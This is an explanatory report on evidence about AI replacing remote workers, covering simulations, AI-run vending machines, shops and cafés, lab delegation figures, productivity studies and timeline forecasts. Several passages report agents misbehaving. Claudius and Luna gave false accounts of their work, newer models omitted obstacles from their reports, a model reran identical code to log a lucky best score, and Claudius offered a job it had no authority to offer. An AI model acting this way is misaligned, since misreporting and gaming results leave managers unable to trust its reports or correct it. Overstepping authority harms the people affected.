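Both benchmarks start afresh with each task, so the agent never has to deal with the consequences of decisions it made weeks earlier. In Vending-Bench, a simulation from the AI safety company Andon Labs, an agent runs a single vending-machine business for hundreds of simulated days. Each step is simple, such as emailing a supplier or changing a price. In early tests, the best models sometimes finished with more money than a human player, but their results varied widely between runs. Agents tended to use their tools less after about 120 days, and those with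 more memory did worse. One agent had poor sales because it managed its stock badly, but it blamed the machine's location.

All these figures come from 2024 and 2025 models, and today's models would probably do far better, as they have on other tests of office work. A more lasting problem is that the colleagues and customers are simulated too. A language model playing a supplier may answer every email promptly and in full, which real suppliers often don't do.

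### Letting an agent run a business

Andon Labs and Anthropic moved the vending business into the real world in 2025, with a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad in Anthropic's San Francisco office. An agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs acted as wholesaler and filled the shelves.

Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused requests for harmful goods. But it passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. For a time, it also told customers to send money to an account it had made up. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run vending machines.

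Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a more successful second phase, with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before replying to a customer, and considered this one of the most useful changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

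Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents used the same model and shared many weaknesses. When one agent supervises another, some mistakes are likely to get past both.

The agents also took little account of the limits on what they could do. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer. It had no authority to do so, and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters talked the vending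 agent into giving away all its stock.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the vending machine had led to AI-run shops and cafés within a year. In San Francisco, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a three-year lease, $100,000, a company card and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Luna predicted that it would do so within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna hired staff, chose the goods and set the opening hours. A reporter who visited in April found many candles, but no price tags and no sign outside (The Star, *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?*, 2026).

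By August the shop had still not made a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and reconsider. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Co-founder Lukas Petersson thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

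Andon Labs also put an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor tables. It then bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. It ordered too much bread on some days and ordered too late on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. After about a month, the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, including some setup costs.

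*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that six months later, the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the AI alone cost at least as much as the café took in.

These losses are hard to interpret. Many new shops and cafés lose money under human managers, and nobody gave a person the same budget and a similar site for comparison. Luna was running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August, when Anthropic had stronger models. A shop also needs people to serve customers and move stock, so managing one is only partly a remote job.

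The individual mistakes are more informative than the shop's accounts, because a manager who forgets the attendance policy has made a mistake whether or not the shop is profitable. Axel Backlund of Andon Labs thought Luna could do each of the basic tasks, such as buying stock, setting prices and finding staff, but might lack something more strategic. The sales figures could mean that Luna can do the tasks but not the whole job, but a bad location could also produce them.

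### Losing the engineers or losing the AI

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, asks what an employer would give up instead of listing everything in a job. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a company reaches the Automated Coder milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

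This test excludes AI that is only a very good tool. If a person has to finish every piece of work, a company without people gets no finished work, so it would always choose to keep its people. But AI can pass the test long before it can do the whole job.

If AI has raised an invoice clerk's output fivefold, the company could process only 20% of its current invoices without the AI. If 30% of the invoices need no human attention, the company could still process those without the clerk. It would therefore rather lose the clerk than the AI, even though 70% of its invoices would then go unprocessed.

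The preference test corresponds to Cotra's "parity", the point at which losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes Automated Coder as the full automation of coding, which is a higher standard than parity. A forecast for parity may therefore be too early for Automated Coder.

The answer also depends on how long the loss would last. A software company might manage for a week without engineers, because its existing programs would keep running, but over a year it would accumulate faults that nobody understood. The company would also save the engineers' salaries, so managers need to know whether they are comparing output or profit.

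A company could get some indirect evidence without laying anyone off by comparing how much work its engineers finish when its AI service is down with how much its agents finish when the engineers are on holiday. Both interruptions are usually short, and engineers often leave clear instructions before a holiday, so the comparison would probably make the agents look more capable than they are.

### Learning on the job

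Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in June 2025 that the main obstacle to replacing employees was that AI doesn't learn on the job. He had spent more than 100 hours building tools that use language models for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated the models' work at about five out of ten, which was useful, but he had no good way to help them improve because a user can only rewrite a model's instructions. Employees, he argued, become valuable by noticing small failures, getting feedback from their boss and improving with practice.

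Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending them away at the first mistake and writing notes for the next student. No student would learn to play from reading notes, however good those notes were. He granted that models pick up a user's preferences during a long session, but said they lose that understanding when the session ends.

The usual reply is that an AI can keep its experience as text. It can reread old conversations if its context window is long enough, and it can keep notes on everything else. Companies already rely on written procedures because employees forget things and leave, and an agent can read a thousand pages of procedures before starting work.

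A long context window alone probably isn't enough. A million-token window holds about four weeks of thought, using Aschenbrenner's figure of 240,000 tokens a week. A six-month trial would need more than six million tokens, and the agent would still have to find the right detail among them. Notes are shorter, but somebody has to decide what to write down, and the clerk may not know on Tuesday that a remark in the call about the fryers will explain an odd payment on Thursday.

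Project Vend provides evidence for both sides. In the first phase, an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end its discount codes, but was offering them again within days. In the second phase, customer records, visible costs and required checks helped it avoid many of its earlier mistakes. Anthropic compared such procedures to institutional memory. But people designed most of these changes, and the model improved at the same time, so the better results don't show that the agent learned from experience.

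The 2026 shops show more clearly what was missing. An Andon Labs employee quoted by Landymore said Mona forgot what it had ordered once the order dropped out of its context window. Better records of orders might fix that. Luna's failure is harder to fix with more storage, because the attendance policy was already in its memory and the agent found it when told to look. It lacked the habit of connecting a late employee with a rule it had written months before.

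Written memory therefore seems able to supply many of the facts that an employee would remember, as long as the agent consults it at the right times. There is weaker evidence that an agent can acquire skill this way. When Epoch AI's writer gave Claude forty comments on an article, Claude acted on many of them, but the draft still wasn't good enough to use. None of these trials used the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so they can't show that the problem is still as serious as Patel thought.

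A company can test whether an agent learns by correcting it once and later giving it the same problem in a different form. For example, a manager might tell the agent in March not to pay a disputed invoice until the supplier issues a credit note. In June, a different supplier could bill the company for too many ovens, and the agent should hold the payment without being told again. The company should keep the same model throughout and compare the agent's sixth month with its first. If it upgraded the model halfway through, it couldn't tell how much of any improvement came from learning.

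If AI does learn to improve through practice, it may have an advantage over any employee, because copies working in a thousand companies could pool what they learn. But an agent that has learned from one company's accounts would also hold information about its customers and debts, so a developer would have to separate the general lessons from these confidential details before sharing the lessons.

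### Reporting problems honestly

An employer can tolerate a fair number of mistakes if the worker reports them. Suppose an agent handles 400 invoices a month and fails on 20. If it reports all 20, a person spending five minutes on each can deal with them in under two hours. If it reports only 15, the other five are among the 385 invoices it marked as finished, and checking all of those at the same pace would take about 32 hours.

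The agents in these trials often gave false accounts of their work. Claudius insisted that it would deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer, then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never happened. According to OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written summary in an incident database, Luna lied about what it had done in the shop. These incidents don't show whether the agents meant to deceive, but a manager who relied on the agents' accounts would be misinformed either way.

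Leaving something out can do just as much harm, and newer models don't always do better. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests these models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions.

Such instructions are a legitimate part of set-up, since employers also tell new staff what to report. But they only reduced the problem, and a company that uses the same model without them may get less reliable reports. A trial should use the instructions the agent will have at work. Testers can remove a file or lock an account the agent needs, then compare its report with the log of what it did. They should count tasks the agent wrongly reports as finished separately from those it admits it couldn't do, because a manager can see from the report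 which tasks need attention only if the agent admits the failure.

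## Looking for the milestone in workplaces

If AI could replace remote workers, some employers would replace them, and outsiders could see the effects. For instance, companies would advertise fewer remote jobs, and freelancers would have to cut their prices. But these changes also happen for reasons unrelated to AI.

Suppose the kitchen-equipment company's clerk resigns and the company doesn't advertise the job. An AI agent may have taken over the inbox. But restaurants may also be buying fewer fryers, an accounting firm abroad may now keep the books, or the manager may be doing the invoices.

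| Sign | What else could cause it | What would help to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer vacancies | High interest rates, earlier over-hiring, work moving abroad | Whether less exposed jobs at the same companies fell too |
| Lower freelance prices | More freelancers, weaker demand | Prices for the same piece of work over time |
| Staff cuts blamed on AI | Falling sales, a wish to impress investors | Who does the work six months later |
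| Long unsupervised agent runs | Agents going in circles, or work nobody needed | How much of the result people used unchanged |
| More output from the same staff | Better tools, longer hours, lower quality | The value of the output, not its volume |

AI can also have a large effect without the expected sign appearing. If AI does the easy freelance jobs and people do the hard ones, the average price of the remaining jobs could rise.

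### Delegated work at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI developers use agents more heavily than almost anyone, and they have begun to publish figures on how the agents perform. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the work its researchers give to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated the share of tasks agents finished without human intervention in March and October. The share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

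Average success rates obscure large differences between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Writing that code is core engineering work, and an engineer whose job it was could not hand it over to the agents.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If an agent's success rate stayed at 79% on monitoring and 25% on other tasks, and monitoring grew from 20% to 60% of the tasks delegated, the overall rate would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agent. Changes in delegation could also hide improvement, because people tend to give harder work to an agent they have learned to trust.

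An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, reports that a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

Long runs are even harder to interpret. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports an October average of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day. That is about 46 hours of running time, which four agents could reach by running for eleven and a half hours each. The average measures activity rather than the quality of the work, and some of the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop".

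Heavy use is also expensive. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of computing a day in October. A clerk paid $30 an hour costs $240 a day, so agents used this intensively would cost ten times as much. An agent that only has to match invoices would probably need less computing, but researchers' enthusiasm for agents doesn't show that they would be worth the money in a lower-paid job.

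People outside the AI companies also delegate long tasks to AI. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of a sample of individual Codex users had delegated at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. A model estimated how long the tasks would take, and Codex may not have completed all of them.

Anthropic uses a different measure, introduced in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. It rates how automated each kind of AI research work is, from no AI involvement to AI working entirely alone. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how people did each type, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating.

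By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it entirely alone. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The 26% figure is more relevant to the remote-work milestone than the lack of fully unsupervised work, because human employees have supervisors too. But like an exposure index, the figure measures a share of work rather than counting whole jobs.

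### How much faster programmers work

An experiment can show whether AI speeds people up by comparing similar work done with and without AI. METR (2026) began one in August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source programmers, who listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task, and the programmers recorded how long each one took. The study covered more than 800 tasks.

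Ten of the programmers had taken part in an earlier study, in which AI tools made tasks take 19% longer. This time, AI cut the time these ten needed by 18%, making them about 1.2 times as fast. The 47 new recruits needed 4% less time, making them 1.04 times as fast. Both uncertainty ranges include no effect.

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and the pay had fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

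Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Six would take two hours each by hand, and AI saves 5% on them. The other four would take five hours each by hand but one hour each with AI, so the programmer keeps them out of the study. METR would measure a speed-up of 1.05 times on the six that remain. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts the time from 32 hours to 15.4, a speed-up of 2.1 times.

These numbers are invented, and the bias may be much smaller. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data using assumptions chosen to favour high speed-ups, and still estimated a speed-up of only about 20%. But no reanalysis can recover the tasks that nobody submitted. METR also found it hard to time people who worked on something else while an agent was running.

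Anthropic reported a far higher figure in April 2026 from a survey of its technical staff. On average, they put their productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, then an unreleased model, at around four times compared with having no AI. The average was a geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few very large answers.

Part of the gap is probably real. The model was newer than any in METR's experiment, and Anthropic's staff are unusually skilled at using AI. But it isn't clear what the staff were estimating. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that "productivity uplift" has several meanings. It could mean how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, or how much faster people would have to do everything, including meetings, to make up for losing AI.

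The two can differ widely because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a programmer using AI spends 30 hours of a week on an important feature and 10 hours on charts, each of which would have taken 60 hours without AI. The week's work would then have taken 120 hours without AI, three times as long. But without AI the programmer would have skipped the charts and finished two thirds of the feature in the same 40 hours. If the charts are worth little, the true gain is only slightly more than 1.5 times.

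METR (2026) found a similar pattern when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median answers about the *value* of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question.

Even those answers may be too high. Seven people claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions about value. METR could look up the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. In METR's early 2025 experiment, people overestimated the time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who know about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

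In a survey of 101 people in OpenAI's November report, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. If six people with agents are worth at least as much as ten without, each person produces at least about 1.7 times as much with agents. The choice was hypothetical, and a manager who had to dismiss four people in ten might choose differently.

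| Evidence | Who | What it measures | Speed-up or gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR experiment | 47 new recruits | Time per task | 1.04 times (range 0.9 to 1.2) |
| METR experiment | 10 returning programmers | Time per task | 1.2 times (range 0.9 to 1.6) |
| METR survey | 349 technical workers | Value of work | 1.4 to 2 times |
| METR survey | The same people | Speed | 3 times |
| Redwood Research | One researcher's guess about Anthropic | Speed at everything employees do | 1.55 times |
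| OpenAI survey | 101 people | Headcount they would trade for agents | About 1.7 times |
| Anthropic survey | Technical staff | "Productivity" | About 4 times |

Most of this evidence fits a 1.5- to 2-fold gain in value for heavy users in spring 2026. The difference between 1.5 and 4 matters to forecasters, who extrapolate from such figures. It matters less for judging whether AI can replace programmers, because every figure describes people working *with* AI.

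Anthropic also asked 18 staff members whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it an even chance with three more months of work on its scaffold. Staff said its weaknesses included managing a vague, week-long task alone and understanding the organisation's priorities. In one case, the model finished speeding up a program, then ran about 160 more trials, mostly of identical code, to get a lucky measurement that it could record as a new best.

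### More code from each person

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. This appears to show output rising with flat staffing, though The State of AI reports that the company called the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026) calculates that eight times the code would still imply that researchers are more than twice as productive, if each line is as good and as concise as before. That condition is hard to meet because agents often write long-winded code. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree about the assumptions.

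A better measure of output for an AI company is how quickly its models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But the assessment had no comparison group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

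Faster progress also doesn't require AI that can replace researchers. Calculators and compilers sped up science without doing any scientist's job. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that AI cannot yet automate AI research, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

### Young workers and freelancers

Employment records cover far more kinds of remote work than the AI companies' figures do, but they become available later. The best-known studies use data from before the agents of 2026.

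In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records covering millions of American workers. They compared occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed occupations at the same companies. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed after late 2022. For example, if the number of young workers in a company's less exposed jobs grew from 100 to 105, the number in its exposed jobs would have fallen from 100 to about 91.

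Comparing jobs within each company rules out explanations that affect the whole company, such as a fall in sales, but not causes specific to an occupation, such as technology companies having hired too many programmers during the pandemic. However, the result held when the economists left out technology companies, and when they left out occupations that people can do remotely.

Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. If AI could do the whole job, employers would have little reason to keep the more expensive staff. The pattern fits better with AI doing the simpler tasks that companies used to give to beginners, while experienced people check the results. It also fits a hiring freeze, which affects the youngest first because they are looking for a first job.

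*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found that adopting chatbots had no detectable effect on workers' pay or hours in Denmark. The study surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks and programmers, and linked their answers to official records. It compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who had not, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. Users saved about 3% of their time, or roughly an hour a week for a full-time clerk, which is too little for an employer to cut a job.

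The American and Danish results may both be right. Young people in the most exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so their losses could easily disappear in an average over all ages. Comparing users with non-users could also miss some of the harm, because a survey of a company's workers leaves out the beginners it stopped hiring.

Freelance markets should react sooner, because a client can stop buying without firing anyone. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied Upwork in the months after ChatGPT's release. Freelancers offering services such as writing and editing got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than freelancers in less affected fields. The best-rated freelancers were affected too. A chatbot that was weak by today's standards caused this drop, which shows that clients respond quickly when AI is good enough for some of their work, but not how much of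 that work AI can do now.

### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of a business that replaced remote staff with AI. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, two thirds of the total. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and that customers now resolved their problems in under two minutes, down from 11. The company had also stopped hiring, and its workforce shrank as people left.

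In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people to answer customers remotely, on flexible hours, so that customers could always reach a person if they wanted to. It kept the assistant, and by the end of that year it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents.

Neither the first announcement nor the rehiring is good evidence about the whole job, though many people cite the first as proof that AI can replace service staff, or the second as proof that it can't. Two thirds of conversations can be much less than two thirds of the work. Suppose the simplest two thirds took a person 5 minutes each and the rest took 23, for an average of 11 minutes. An assistant that handled every simple conversation would then be doing work that took up about 30% of the staff's time,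 and the remaining staff would have a harder job than before.

Klarna also calculated the number of agents from its volume of chats, rather than counting people who had lost their jobs. The quality problem arose with 2024 models, and a company that tried the same thing today might succeed. The case is therefore more useful as a warning about company announcements than as a measure of what AI can do.

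### Slow adoption and announced cuts

AI may be able to do a job even if few employers use it for that job. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's own legal, finance and recruiting teams began to use Codex for most of their AI work only around April 2026, later than other departments, even though they had access to the tools. The date of adoption doesn't show whether Codex wasn't good enough for legal work until then or the lawyers hadn't tried it.

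Use can also fall while ability stays the same, so tracking use alone can mislead. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run Astra because of signs that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The following week, Astra's share of the chips for one kind of training work fell by 59%, though the model was no worse than before. The researchers moved most of that computing to other models.

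The opposite mistake is to take a company's word that AI is the reason for its job cuts. Investors would rather hear that a company is adopting AI than that it hired too many people. Some companies may also cut staff because they expect AI to do the work, then discover that it can't. An announcement shows only that managers believe the work can go on without those people, or want others to believe it.

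It takes some months to find out whether they were right. If the kitchen-equipment company leaves the clerk's job empty and gives the work to an agent, the useful evidence is who works on the accounts six months later. Suppose suppliers are being paid correctly and on time, but the manager spends six hours a week on disputes that the clerk used to settle. At $60 an hour, that time costs $360 a week, compared with $1,200 for the clerk's wages. If the agent costs less than $840 a week, the company has saved money and eliminated a job. But the agent needs more supervision than a new clerk would, so it has not met the milestone for that job.

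## Forecasting when it will be reached

In the November 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Habryka gives their medians as 4, 13 and 40 years, which correspond to late 2027, 2036 and 2063. Each forecaster thought the milestone was as likely as not to be reached by their median date, so if late 2027 passes without it, that alone won't prove Kokotajlo wrong.

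Cotra and Kokotajlo reasoned in much the same way, starting from the computing power needed to train a capable enough AI. Cotra expected automating remote work to take larger models and more tinkering, partly because AI was still poor at learning from the text in its prompt and at handling inputs designed to confuse it. She had also seen useful products arrive later than she expected. Kokotajlo accepted that making things work in practice was slow, but thought this would add only a few years.

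Erdil gave a 50% chance that forecasts based on computing power captured most of what mattered. If they did, he would have roughly agreed with Cotra. If they did not, he saw no clear route to AGI, and that possibility pushed his median decades later.

### How their forecasts have moved

| Forecaster | November 2023 median | Later statements |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 | April 2026: automated coding by mid-2028. November 2026: his team gives a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 |
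| Cotra | 2036 | November 2026: evidence from Anthropic points to much earlier dates than most outside researchers had projected |
| Erdil | 2063 | April 2025: full automation of remote work by about 2045, with a 30% chance by 2035 |

Erdil's change is the easiest to interpret because his median fell from 40 years to 20 while his target stayed nearly the same. Kokotajlo's targets have varied. In April 2026, AI Futures Project moved his median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, but that milestone covers only software. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the team's November forecast, which is for AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is harder than matching ordinary remote workers. The 35–65% range covers the whole team and assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

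Cotra's dates moved earlier after the dialogue, mainly because AI improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. Consumer products disappointed her, though, because she had expected an agent that could book flights and do simple shopping well enough for her to use it. In January 2026 she made forecasts for the year, and a month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she thought the ones about software were much too conservative.

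Other forecasters have changed direction together. According to FutureSearch, Kokotajlo, Amodei and the community on the forecasting site Metaculus all moved their dates later between 2025 and early 2026. Then everyone in its sample who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because their current forecast should already include any change they expect.

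Such reversals can happen within months. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's team judged that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the scenario they had published the year before. In November, using a different measure, they concluded that the speed-up of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario.

### Revenue and the remote wage bill

A forecast made by extrapolation can depend on which trend is chosen. Erdil points out that no benchmark measures how much remote work AI can automate, and that extrapolating from labour's share of the US economy would put the milestone a century or more away. He prefers to use revenue, particularly Nvidia's, because the company publishes it every quarter and sells chips to most of the industry.

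The method assumes that AI will be able to do all remote work at about the time when spending on it matches what employers now pay remote workers. With the latest figures, it works like this:

1. Take the world's remote wage bill, about $20 trillion a year, as the threshold.
2. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for a single quarter in November 2026, which is about **$463 billion** a year.
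3. Divide $20 trillion by $463 billion to get 43, which is 5.4 doublings.
4. Nvidia's revenue doubled over the past year. If it keeps doing so, it reaches the threshold in 5.4 years, in **2032**.

Erdil did the same calculation in April 2025 and got seven to eight years, or 2032 to 2033. The date has barely changed in 19 months, so Nvidia's revenue has stayed close to his exponential path. He also plotted a linear path, because the company had been adding about $80 billion a year to its annual revenue since early 2023. Over the past year, it added about $235 billion, nearly three times as much.

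He thought revenue would follow a path between the two, with the growth rate falling by about 30% at each doubling. The table restarts all these paths from today's revenue.

| Path | Years to $20 trillion | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue doubles every year | 5.4 | 2032 |
| The next doubling takes a year, and growth slows by 30% at each one after that | 14 | 2041 |
| Revenue grows by $235 billion every year | 83 | 2110 |
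| Revenue grows by $80 billion every year | 244 | 2271 |

There are good reasons to expect some slowing. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. Chips are also hard to make, and Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the number of machines that print them is growing by only about 20% a year. $20 trillion of chips would equal about a sixth of the world's output, so Nvidia's customers would need to earn an extraordinary amount to pay for them.

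The $20 trillion threshold is at least as uncertain as the growth rate. If AI did remote work for a tenth of human wages, the equivalent threshold would be $2 trillion, which Nvidia's revenue would reach around the end of 2028 at its present growth rate. Spending could also reach $20 trillion without AI being able to do every remote job, if much of it went on training new models, controlling robots or entertaining people.

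AI developers' revenue is closer to what customers pay for AI's work, and it has grown faster. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. In July, Wiblin thought OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for a combined $200 billion a year by the end of 2026. If that then grew 4.7 times a year, it would reach $20 trillion a year at the end of 2029.

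Three more years of such growth are hard to believe. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its rate in the first half of 2026, it alone would equal the output of the whole world in early 2028. Growth has to slow, but nobody knows whether that will happen before or after revenue reaches the total wages paid for remote work.

### Chips and brains

Erdil's other calculation builds on his assumption that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces.

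The brains of 8 billion people perform roughly 10^25 operations a second, at 10^15 each. If chips keep improving at their present rate, in 20 years a dollar will buy 3 × 10^20 operations. Spending $10 trillion a year at that price would buy 10^26 operations a second, about ten times as many as all human brains perform. Erdil takes 20 years from now as a reasonable default date for AI's work to overtake people's in economic importance, which is one reason his median forecast is 20 years.

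Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform 4 × 10^21 operations a second at the end of 2024, and capacity would have to grow by about 66% a year from that level to get there. Wiblin says the world's available computing power has been tripling every year. If that continued, AI chips would match all human brains by the end of 2031.

Matching only remote workers would take less computing power. If 500 million people worldwide have fully remote jobs, matching their brains would take 125 times the computing power available in late 2024. That much would be available by spring 2029 if the supply tripled every year. Developers also need chips for training, so the real date would be later, but an AI can work at night, so matching these workers might take fewer chips than there are workers.

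The figure for the brain is a rough guess, and an AI might need much more or much less. Wiblin describes some evidence from Redwood Research's analysis of METR's software tasks. The cost of completing a task with an AI stayed at around 3% of the cost of a person, even as the tasks became longer. If a programmer costs $100 an hour, that is $3 for an hour's worth of work. If an H100 chip rents for about $3 an hour, the AI uses roughly one chip-hour to replace one human hour, which is close to Erdil's assumption.

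So an AI can be far cheaper than a programmer and still need about as much computing power as Erdil expects. For well-paid work, the supply of chips then limits automation more than their price does. Erdil also expected the revenue from each chip to stay flat or fall until AI had automated much more of the economy. Instead, the rent for an H100 has risen by about half since late 2025, even though much better chips are available. This suggests that customers get more value from each chip than he expected.

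### Longer and longer tasks

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. A forecaster decides how long a horizon would be enough to replace a worker, then counts the doublings needed to get there from the current horizon. This assumes that difficulty rises regularly with task length, and that an AI able to do long enough tasks could do the whole job.

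According to Wiblin, the horizon doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled about every four months since. By July 2026 the best models had reached the top of METR's scale, so nobody could measure them precisely, but they often completed tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. Starting from 16 hours in July 2026 gives these dates:

| Horizon needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
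|---|---|---|
| A working month (170 hours) | Late summer 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | Late 2028 | Mid-2030 |

It isn't clear which row to use, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. An accounts clerk spends most of the year on short tasks, and the hard part is connecting them.

The human times may also be too long. METR times people who have never seen the code before, while a company would give the task to someone who knows it well. Wiblin thinks such a person might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. If so, the AI's true horizon is a tenth as long, and reaching the same target takes another 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the faster rate.

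A 50% success rate is not enough to replace anyone, either. By METR's rule of thumb, a model with that rate always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help with the tasks it sometimes completes, but a company would still need people for those it never does.

The biggest weakness is that the same model can have very different horizons for different kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts a horizon of years to decades at the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. This doesn't imply that the same AI could run an accounts department for decades. In the Remote Labor Index, longer projects were no harder for AI than short ones, which also casts doubt on forecasts based on horizons.

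### Coding uplift

Kokotajlo and his colleagues now give more weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the uplift *minus one*, the part that AI adds. If that part doubles every D months:

> Months remaining = D × log₂[(target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1)]

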